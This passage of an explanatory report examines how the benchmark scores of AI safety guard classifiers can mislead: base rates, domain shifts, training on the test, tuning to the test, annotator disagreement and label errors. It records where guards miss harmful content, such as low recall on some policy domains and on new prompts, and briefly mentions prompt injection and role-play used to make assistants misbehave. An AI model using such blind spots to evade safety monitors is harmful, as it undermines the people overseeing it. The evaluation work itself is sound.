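Every version was tested on the same messages, so base rates can't account for the differences in their results. ConvAbuse, the best of the six outside datasets, is also the closest to ToxicChat in form because it consists of abusive conversations with chatbots. Combining all six did not help. The ToxicChat paper explains that social media users tend to state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look friendly.

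Newer guard models do better, but their scores vary with the evaluation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on ToxicChat from 0.51 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 to 0.83 for two Qwen3Guard models in their more permissive setting. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports scores from 0.18 to 0.61 for fifteen guards run in September 2026, with Llama Guard 4 at 0.26. Part of the gap may come from the choice of messages. The Qwen3Guard evaluation generally followed the settings of the *WildGuard* paper, which cover only the human-labelled part of ToxicChat, where toxic messages are nearly twice as common.

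Many guards in the Qwen report score 0.97 or more on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. These scores differ from those on ToxicChat partly because the two sets contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms are impossible. Recall is a fairer comparison because false alarms don't affect it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its own guard missed 21% of the harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, a dataset from NVIDIA, and 58% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat.

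### One guard in eight domains

Kang and colleagues built GuardSet-X, also called Poly-Guard, to test guard models against the rules of particular industries. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains and extracted over 1,000 rules. For each rule, they had language models write a violation and a harmless text on the same subject. They tested 19 guard models, and the table shows the range for some of them.

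| Guard model | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multimodal moderation model | 0.00 (code generation) | 0.59 (cybersecurity) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.05 (EU AI Act) | 0.84 (cybersecurity) |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.52 (EU AI Act) | 0.86 (cybersecurity) |
| WildGuard | 0.55 (code generation) | 0.87 (finance) |
| MD-Judge 2 | 0.57 (code generation) | 0.89 (cybersecurity) |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.64 (code generation) | 0.90 (finance) |

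Llama Guard 4's recall ranged from 3.4% on violations of European privacy law to 75.9% on cybersecurity. The base rate cannot explain this range, because every domain in the dataset has about as many harmful items as harmless ones. On such balanced data, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67, and Llama Guard 4 did better than that only on cybersecurity.

A low score here does not necessarily mean a guard is defective. Meta, for example, did not design Llama Guard 4 to enforce the EU AI Act. But an employer or a bank that chose Llama Guard 4 for its score on a general benchmark would not get the same score on the organization's own rules. The dataset also has limits as a forecast of performance in deployment, because its texts are synthetic and most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

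An average score can also rise while the score for one kind of harm falls. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 of the Llama Guard series rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, largely because the later versions cover more kinds of harm. But the score on hate speech fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth, so an operator whose main problem is hate speech might have got worse results by upgrading.

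### A ranking that depends on the weights

In Harsh and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, Qwen Guard had the best recall, at 84%, compared with 33% for Llama Guard and 25% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard. These figures depend on the sources of the harmful items. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 73% of them, while HarmBench and StrongREJECT together supplied less than 1%. The last column below shows recall with all four sources weighted equally.

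| Guard model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | Recall, all items | Recall, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 100% | 55% | 80% | 95% | 84% | 82% |
| Nemotron Safety | 99% | 100% | 73% | 88% | 77% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 100% | 100% | 67% | 93% | 74% | 90% |
| MD-Judge | 99% | 100% | 62% | 94% | 71% | 89% |
| Granite Guardian | 99% | 100% | 62% | 86% | 69% | 87% |

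With equal weights, Qwen Guard drops from first place to last among these five, although the guards' decisions are the same. Equal weights are no more correct than the original ones, and the StrongREJECT result comes from only 154 prompts. But a product that mainly receives direct requests for harmful help would have good reason to prefer one of the other four. Llama Guard's recall also depends on the mix of content, since it caught only a third of all harmful items but 81% of those about violence.

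A classifier's scores can differ between datasets for reasons other than content. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4's F1 on assistants' replies was 0.44 on the SafeRLHF dataset and 0.89 on XSTest. The Qwen team measured almost the same gap, so it is unlikely to be noise. The two datasets may draw the line between harmful and harmless in different places. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, note that moderation datasets differ in how they define hate and toxicity and in which targets and languages they cover, so a comparison across datasets usually combines the effects of these differences.

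### A random day on Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from all those posted on September 21, 2022. The samples covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators labelled each tweet. Public hate speech classifiers had an average precision of 87% on hand-written test cases, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets.

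Much of this drop comes from the low base rate, since only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Perspective API had an average precision of 43% on tweets from India and 12% on tweets from the United States, but hate was more than three times as common in the Indian sample. Each score is roughly 25 times the base rate in its sample, which is the average precision random guessing would get.

The classifiers' errors are better evidence that the mix of content shifted. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifiers rated most hateful in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Such tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful remarks to discuss them. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in academic datasets in two thirds of the twelve samples, and the classifiers missed it disproportionately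 often in ten of the twelve.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that classifiers did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). Performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data. This fits the idea that a dataset's mix of content matters more than its size, but there are only twelve data points and the base rate varies among them.

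### Harmless messages that sound dangerous

A classifier can get a low false-positive rate on a test whose harmless examples are recipes and travel questions, but it might still flag a novelist's murder scene or a nurse's question about overdoses. Researchers therefore add harmless examples that share a subject or vocabulary with harmful ones. XSTest and GuardSet-X contain such examples, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* uses pairs of topics such as drugs and pharmacology.

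Some harmless content exposes real weaknesses in safety classifiers. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests in one Russian test set, but 37% of harmless replies about cybercrime in another. Across three sets of harmless replies, its false-positive rate was 4%, 19% and 56%. The highest rate comes from 71 replies, most of which continued role-play that a user had started to make the assistant misbehave. Even so, the lower end of its margin of error is 45%, far above the other two rates.

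Adding harmless messages that sound dangerous makes a test harder, but not necessarily more realistic. Suppose a guard flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless messages and 20% of harmless messages that sound dangerous. The table shows its precision if recall is 90% and 1% of all messages are harmful.

| Setting | Harmless messages that sound dangerous | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
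| Test with ordinary messages only | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| General assistant | 2% | 0.9% | 51% |
| Test with many hard items | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Computer-security help desk | 80% | 16% | 5% |

The test with ordinary messages overstates the guard's performance for both products. The test with many hard items still overstates it for the help desk but greatly understates it for the general assistant, whose developer might then reject a usable guard or raise the threshold and miss more harm. Pavlou and colleagues describe the equivalent effect in medicine, where a study underestimates a test's accuracy if it leaves out the clear-cut cases.

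*ExpGuard* (2026) found a case in which public benchmarks seemed to overstate false alarms. The stricter "defensive" version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard wrongly flagged between 12% and 55% of the harmless items in public benchmarks, but only 6.7% of harmless prompts about finance, medicine and law. A bank or clinic that relied on the public figures would have expected 1.8 to 8 times as many false alarms as the guard produced on these prompts. The guard also missed 22% of the harmful prompts in those fields, including 32% of the medical ones, so its low false-alarm rate did not show that it was safe to use.

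Developers could report the false-positive rate separately for ordinary and dangerous-sounding messages. Operators could then weight each rate by that message type's share of their own traffic, which they cannot do with a single combined rate.

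## When the classifier has already seen the test

Even a test with the right mix of content can overstate a classifier's recall, because developers can train on anything that is public. The classifier may have memorised particular test items, or it may have learned the habits of the people who wrote and labelled the dataset. Either raises the score above what the classifier would get on new content of the same kind. This can happen in four ways:

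- *Exact copies.* The training data contain test items word for word.
- *Near copies.* The training data contain paraphrases, translations or lightly edited versions of test items.
- *Training on the same dataset.* A developer trains on a dataset's official training split and reports a score on its test split.
- *Tuning to the test.* A developer tries many versions or settings and keeps whichever scores best on the public test.

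Strictly speaking, only exact and near copies of test examples in the training data count as contamination. Training on a dataset's official training split is accepted practice, but the resulting score measures performance on that dataset, not on a product's traffic.

### Training and testing on the same dataset

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a small guard model at Apple on data from ToxicChat, WildGuard and the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench. On WildGuard's test data, the model had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the best earlier guard they cite. On OpenAI's moderation set, which was not in the training data, it had an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.81 for the earlier guard. Ilin and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's set covers kinds of harm that their training data lacked. Their model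 did not fall behind on every dataset outside its training data, as it scored slightly higher than the earlier guard on HarmBench.

Guards also tend to do well on datasets from their own makers. In the prompt tests of the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, NVIDIA's guard has the highest F1 on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, and WildGuard ties for first on WildGuardTest, though neither has the best average. This can happen even if the guard hasn't memorised any test items, because a guard and a test from the same team usually share a definition of harm.

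Fomin (2026) measured the advantage in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of language models to detect malicious prompts, including prompt injections, which try to hijack an AI system's instructions. The training data came from 18 public datasets. The area under the ROC curve was 0.997 on the official test splits that six of them provide. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The table shows accuracy on the six datasets.

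| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The gaps probably arise because datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy, and eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them as the source reveals the label. But the gap still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy on left-out datasets by only 0.7 points.

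A live product is more like the right-hand column, unless its operator trains the classifier on its own traffic.

### Exact and near copies

OpenAI's moderation set has no training split, so researchers who want to train on it have to make one. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) divides the 1,680 texts into 1,344 for training and 336 for testing. This is fair within the paper, but anyone who later tested the resulting model on the full set would be using mostly its own training data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) lists a training set with 135 prompts from HarmBench, 133 from StrongREJECT and 103 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. The study takes care to keep copies out of its own tests, but an ordinary XSTest score for a monitor trained on this data would partly measure memorisation.

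Overlap can also spread when researchers reuse each other's files. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that several papers train and evaluate language models on overlapping subsets of BeaverTails, and it builds separate subsets instead.

Near copies often come from synthetic data. Ilin and colleagues had language models paraphrase and expand existing queries, including some from ToxicChat and WildGuard, into a million new ones. They kept the synthetic ToxicChat queries that most resembled real validation examples, and F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77. This is a sensible way to adapt a classifier to one kind of content, but it makes the ToxicChat score a weaker guide to how well the classifier handles other kinds.

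Measured recall is an average over leaked and new items, so the effect of leakage depends on how many items leaked. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of new harmful items and every leaked one. Its measured recall would rise only to 81.2% if 6% of the harmful test items had leaked, but to 90% if half of them had.

In the safety datasets that researchers have checked, near copies of test posts in the training data made little difference to scores. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined five datasets of offensive language from Twitter in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*. In one, 21% of posts were duplicates or near-duplicates. When they removed training posts that closely matched a test post, F1 on that dataset fell only from 84.2% to 83.0%, and on another it rose by two points. On a small dataset of rumours, the same procedure cut F1 from 62.6% to 43.0%, so near copies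 can matter a lot in other tasks.

In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) made new training and test sets from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0, keeping all replies to the same prompt in the same set. Only 2, 8 and 7 test replies, respectively, repeated a training reply, and removing them changed the area under the ROC curve by at most 0.0036. A less careful split could have let more training data into the test sets. Before the split, Kadadekar removed about 11% of the usable replies in Aegis 2.0 as duplicates or contradictory copies.

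### Tuning to the test

A developer can inflate a score without training on any test items, by testing many versions of a classifier and reporting the best result. Suppose a team builds twenty versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tries each on the same 500 public items. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 83% by luck. The errors of similar models usually overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but a team may try far more than twenty versions. Since developers rarely publish the versions they discard, outsiders can seldom tell how much of a score comes from selection.

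The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* discloses a mild form of this. Its largest guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, and the reported average F1 of 90.0% on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each dataset. Either mode alone averages about 86%, less than the 87.0% of a rival, PolyGuard. Switching modes can be a reasonable way to match different definitions of harm. But an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels for its traffic, so 90.0% is not a fair forecast for either one.

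*GuardNet* (2026) does something similar with thresholds, ranking detectors by the highest F1 that each reaches at any threshold on the test itself.

### A fall from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the top scorers may have trained on public test data, but acknowledges that the comparison cannot prove it.

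Chance cannot explain a gap of 57 points, since the margin of error on the 33.8% is about 8 points either way. But the two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts. By Young's breakdown, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even if it had memorised nothing. The table adds estimates of recall, calculated from Young's overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts.

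| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
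| A filter that never flags | 38% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell 26 points, but its recall hardly changed, so the drop is almost entirely because the new set has few harmless prompts. The three strongest guards, however, caught a much smaller share of the new harmful prompts than of the old ones.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain all of that loss. If Qwen3Guard's recall on unfamiliar public prompts were about 33%, as it was on the new ones, it would have had to memorise about 85% of the harmful public prompts to reach 90%. That is possible if whole datasets went into its training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes 1.19 million training samples and, in explaining how the team collected them, mentions no search for overlap. But the new prompts are probably harder too. Young wrote them for the study and warns that they may favour attacks expected to succeed.

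The two guards with steady recall are weak evidence that the new prompts are no harder, because Llama Guard 3 caught few of the public prompts and Granite Guardian 3.2 wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Young's results therefore give good reason to distrust the ranking on public prompts, but we cannot tell from them how much of the gap is due to contamination.

### Separating memory from difficulty

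Researchers can rewrite each public test item without changing the request or the correct label, then compare a classifier's scores on the two versions. Rewriting may change the difficulty, so they also need to test a classifier that has seen neither version. Suppose the suspect classifier falls from 90% to 70% on the rewrites and the comparison classifier falls from 75% to 68%. About 7 points of the suspect classifier's fall then come from difficulty, and the other 13 suggest familiarity with the originals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* illustrates the need for this control. The language models in that study refused a median of 94% of harmful test prompts, but only 65% after superficial rewording. The study also uses a second model to check that some of its rewrites leave the request unchanged.

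A classifier cannot have memorised test items created after its training data were collected. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) notes that when the developers of the image model CLIP searched its training data for test images, they found none from Hateful Memes, a dataset made after the training cutoff. But newer items may differ in content as well as date. *GuardNet* reports that a prompt-injection detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 on a test that overlaps with public data and zero on a newer set, and calls this memorisation. The newer set, JailbreakBench's behaviours, consists of plain requests. Fomin found that ProtectAI's detector flagged 74% of jailbreaks but 0% of plain harmful requests, so it probably scored zero because it was not built to catch them.

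Keeping a test private prevents its items from being copied directly into training data, but its scores can be usefully compared with those on a public test only if the two tests are equally difficult. The best way to ensure this is to write one pool of items and randomly choose which half to publish. Classifiers trained after publication should then do equally well on both halves unless they have learned from the public one.

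Anyone with access to a classifier's training data can search it for test items. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search in two stages. The first looks for exact matches and for test items that share more than half their text with a training passage, measured in runs of eight words or word fragments. The second retrieves passages with a similar meaning. Without the second stage, a search that finds nothing rules out little more than verbatim copying. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no shared runs of ten or more words or word fragments between its guard's training data and two safety benchmarks for AI agents, but this check would not have caught paraphrases.

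Searching training data for paraphrases can turn up many test questions. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA combined similarity searches with a language model that judged each candidate match. The matches covered 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks, although the matching samples made up only about 0.09% of the post-training data. The software can also fail, and the first version of the tool used for the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) missed one benchmark altogether because of a processing error.

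Fomin found that 10.5% of items in safety datasets were exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were harmless, so they could make false alarms look rarer but could not inflate recall.

Outsiders who cannot see a language model's training data can sometimes check whether it included a text by examining the probabilities the model gives to the text's words. A text outside the training data usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability. The Min-K% Prob test averages the log-probabilities of the least likely words, such as the lowest 10%, and an unusually high average suggests that the text was in the training data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) used the test on Llama 2 and found little sign that the model had been trained on the datasets in the study.

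A model that has seen a test example has not necessarily learned its label. *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's evaluation, asserts that public prompt-injection datasets "almost certainly" appear in the pretraining data of modern detectors, but does not measure the effect on scores. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that, across 35 datasets, overlap with CLIP's training data rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. The largest overlap was 21.5%, on a test of guessing where a photo was taken, but the captions in the training data often did not mention the place. Labelled copies in a classifier's fine-tuning data are more worrying because they include the answer and because, according to work cited in *Olmo 3*, memorisation tends to be strongest near the end of training.

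The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to leak test items into the training data on purpose. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) does this with two general benchmarks, including selected items one, three or five times. Researchers could do the same for safety classifiers by training two that are identical except that one has half of WildGuardTest in its training data. The difference between their scores on that half would show how much contamination raises the score, with difficulty held constant.

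## When annotators disagree about what is harmful

A classifier's score depends on reference labels, and the annotators who supply them often disagree. For CivilComments, Borkan and colleagues define a toxic comment as one so "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" that it would make someone want to leave a conversation, but readers differ in what would make them leave. Precision and recall can therefore change when different people label the same content, even if the classifier stays the same.

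### From several votes to one label

Dataset builders usually show each item to several annotators and keep the majority's answer. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, it gets the same label as one that all ten called toxic. Letting the first comment pass counts as a full error for a classifier, even though four of the ten annotators would have agreed with that decision. Majority voting helps remove careless mistakes, but it also discards sincere minority opinions.

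Annotators often disagree about the items labeled harmful. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but annotators were unanimous about only 1.3%. At least one annotator therefore disagreed on about three quarters of the tweets that the majority called hate speech.

The voting rule also affects the base rate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared human and machine labels on 1.25 million comments from CivilComments. The table shows the share of comments labeled toxic under different voting rules.

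| Who decides that a comment is toxic | Toxic share |
|---|---|
| At least half of the comment's human raters | 7.6% |
| One of its human raters, chosen at random | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, also from Anthropic (5% sample) | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba | 57.0% |

The comments are essentially the same in every row, so a platform could report more or less toxicity than its competitor simply because it combines votes differently or uses another labeller. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) gives another example. Each comment had five ratings, and taking the highest instead of the median often made a comment look more toxic because of a single outlier.

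### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who each call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time, even if they never agree on which items are harmful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p₀, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators label 100 messages.

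| | B says harmful | B says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **A says harmful** | 5 | 5 |
| **A says harmless** | 5 | 85 |

If two annotators label 100 messages and agree on 90, their raw agreement is 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator calls 10% of the messages harmful, they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had instead called half the messages harmful, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement and can be used with more than two annotators.

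Researchers often treat an agreement coefficient of 0.6 as the minimum for good agreement, and some require 0.8, according to *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025). Many toxicity studies fall short. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites an alpha of 0.5 for comments on Wikipedia talk pages and 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech. Percent agreement can be high even when these coefficients are low. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model agreed with two experts on 80% to 87% of its verdicts on counselling replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was below 0.4 because most of the replies were harmful.

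Yue and Vance also tested individual human raters as if they were classifiers, comparing one random rater per comment with the majority of that comment's other raters. The raters had a kappa of 0.43 and a recall of 60%, and the paper's other figures imply a precision of about 39%. A toxicity classifier trained at least partly on CivilComments labels had a kappa of 0.71 with the majority. It was therefore better than a typical rater at predicting the majority's opinion, which is a narrower task than recognising harm.

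### Scoring a classifier against individual opinions

Gordon and colleagues asked how toxicity classifiers would score if each annotator's opinion counted separately. Some disagreement is noise, because people misread comments or change their minds. The researchers therefore tried to estimate each annotator's "primary label", the label that person would give most often if asked repeatedly.

The data from CivilComments included about 100,000 cases in which an annotator had rated the same comment twice. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability p, their two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so we can calculate p from how often annotators contradict themselves. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, they did so 29% of the time, which gives a p of about 18%. For a comment with six toxic votes and four non-toxic ones, an estimated 54% of votes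 are stable opinions that it is toxic, 28% are stable opinions that it is not, and 18% are noise, so about a third of the stable opinions still contradict the majority.

The researchers then drew new reference labels from the stable opinions and scored two classifiers against them. One was a real model with a popular design from a public competition, and the other was a hypothetical "oracle" that always predicts the majority vote.

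| Classifier | Reference | Area under ROC curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | Majority vote | 0.973 | 53% | 83% |
| Real model | Individual stable opinions | 0.726 | 51% | 50% |
| Oracle | Majority vote | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| Oracle | Individual stable opinions | 0.734 | 77% | 49% |

The oracle misses half of the judgments that a comment is toxic because many of them concern comments that most annotators found harmless. Any classifier that gives each comment a single label for everyone will contradict some annotators when they disagree.

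The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because another way of estimating the noise gave the oracle an area of 0.81 instead of 0.73. Gordon and colleagues present the oracle's scores as the best any classifier could achieve, but the oracle outputs only yes or no. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object to them could in principle get a larger area. The gap is still much larger than in a standard image-recognition task, where the oracle matched 91% of stable opinions.

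These adjusted scores measure how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. They are useful to a site that wants its comment section to reflect its readers' standards, but less useful to a company enforcing a specific rule, which may want the classifier to follow the rule even when many users dislike it.

### Who does the rating

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, studied disagreement about the safety of AI assistants. They had 123 Americans, balanced as far as possible by age and ethnicity, each rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They dropped 19 raters for poor work. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and one "yes" was enough to make a rating unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

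The company's trust and safety experts labelled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of all conversations, and in 30% of all conversations only the experts considered the conversation unsafe. A classifier that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would be only 66% accurate against the crowd's labels, and most of its errors would count as false alarms.

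Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind the disagreement by fitting simple rules to each rater's labels. They found three causes:

- *Mistakes about the task.* Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- *Unclear policy.* Some considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without refusing. The experts accepted this, and the instructions did not settle it.
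- *Different values.* In one conversation, a user insisted that the earth is flat and the chatbot kindly steered the talk to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more accepting.

Better training can fix annotators' mistakes about the task, and clearer instructions can fix some of the ambiguity, but neither can determine whose values should count. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. However, with only 350 conversations, differences between small groups are hard to measure. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of chatbot safety ratings, the estimated effects for some small groups could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

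### When models supply the labels

Language models are cheaper than human annotators, and they follow a clear rubric quite well. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a language model judged whether chatbot replies contained a particular violation. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 between two people and 0.71 between a person and the model, though on only 90 items.

Models agree less when the question is broader or the content is ambiguous. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the guard models Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66 with each other, but 0.47 and 0.48 with a third automated judge. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between GPT-4o and human annotators on harmful instructions, and 0.56 on tricky or ambiguous prompts.

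Model errors can also follow a pattern, so adding more labels doesn't average them out. Yue and Vance found that language models wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree. A classifier with the same bias would score well against labels from these models.

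### Label errors when harm is rare

An error rate that hardly affects a balanced test can ruin a measurement on live traffic. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, annotators recognise all of these, and they wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless messages as harmful. The classifier has a true recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. In a random sample of a million messages:

- 1,000 messages are harmful, and the classifier flags 900 of them.
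- Annotators mark another 4,995 harmless messages as harmful, and the classifier flags about 100 of those.
- The reference therefore has 5,995 "harmful" messages, of which the classifier flags about 1,000.

Measured recall is 1,000 / 5,995, or 17%. The classifier appears to miss five sixths of the harm, but 83% of the "harmful" labels are mistakes. On a balanced test set, the same annotators and classifier would give a measured recall of 89.6%, so the labeling mistakes would be hard to notice.

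Harmful messages that annotators miss have a much smaller effect here. If annotators also overlooked a tenth of them, measured recall would fall only from 17% to 15%.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier is no more likely to flag a mislabelled message than any other harmless one. This is often unrealistic, because people and classifiers make mistakes on the same borderline messages. Pinterest uses a language model to label content when it measures live prevalence, and its experts usually find that the model's false positives are borderline, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The table shows how shared mistakes change the result when the classifier's true recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

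| Share of mislabelled messages that the classifier flags | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unrelated mistakes) | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 57% | 16% |
| 100% | 98% | 28% |
| *True values* | *90%* | *4%* |

A low measured recall may therefore reflect poor labels, and a high one may mean only that the classifier shares the annotators' mistakes.

Adding annotators helps if they make mistakes independently. If three annotators did so, each with the same 0.5% error rate, their majority vote would mislabel only about 75 harmless messages in the million, and measured recall would be 84%. If all three misread the same slang, the majority label would still be wrong.

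### Correcting the base rate for label errors

Statisticians have a standard way to remove the effect of label errors from a prevalence estimate, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let q be the share of items labelled harmful, s the labeller's recall and e the labeller's false-positive rate. The labels include correct positives from the harmful items and false ones from the rest, so q = s × b + e × (1 − b), where b is the true base rate. Solving for b gives

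b = (q − e) / (s − e).

In the example above, q is 0.5995%, s is 100% and e is 0.5%, so the formula correctly gives b as 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to labels made by language models, using a smaller set of human labels to estimate s and e.

The formula is least reliable where harm is rare, because it then subtracts e from a measured rate that is nearly equal to it. Suppose a team estimates e from 10,000 messages known to be harmless and finds 50 errors. The 95% margin of error on e is about 0.14 percentage points either way, so the corrected base rate could be anywhere from below zero to 0.24%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset were negative because e was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets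 the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%, its labeller's false-positive rate. The results also become unstable if the labeller is barely better than chance at recognising harm, since s − e is then close to zero.

A labeller can also miss everything it is meant to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that reported no defects in a set of AI agent conversations that contained some. If the measured rate is zero, no adjustment to it can recover the true rate.

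The correction also assumes that error rates are the same for all content. Yue and Vance give an example from CivilComments where this assumption fails. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the human labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku's labels, because deeper replies contain the word "you" more often. The standard correction increased this false trend to 2.02 points. It subtracts the same error rate at every level, which leaves the trend in place, and then divides by s − e, which is about 0.46.

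Pinterest reduces this risk by checking its labeller on items drawn from the same sample as the prevalence estimate. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when the labeller's false-positive rate is at least about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example above, that ratio is more than four fifths.

Even a perfect correction gives only the total amount of harm. It doesn't identify the mislabelled messages, so it cannot restore the classifier's recall from 17% to 90%. Restoring recall would also require knowing how often the classifier flags the annotators' mistakes.

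### What a written policy can fix

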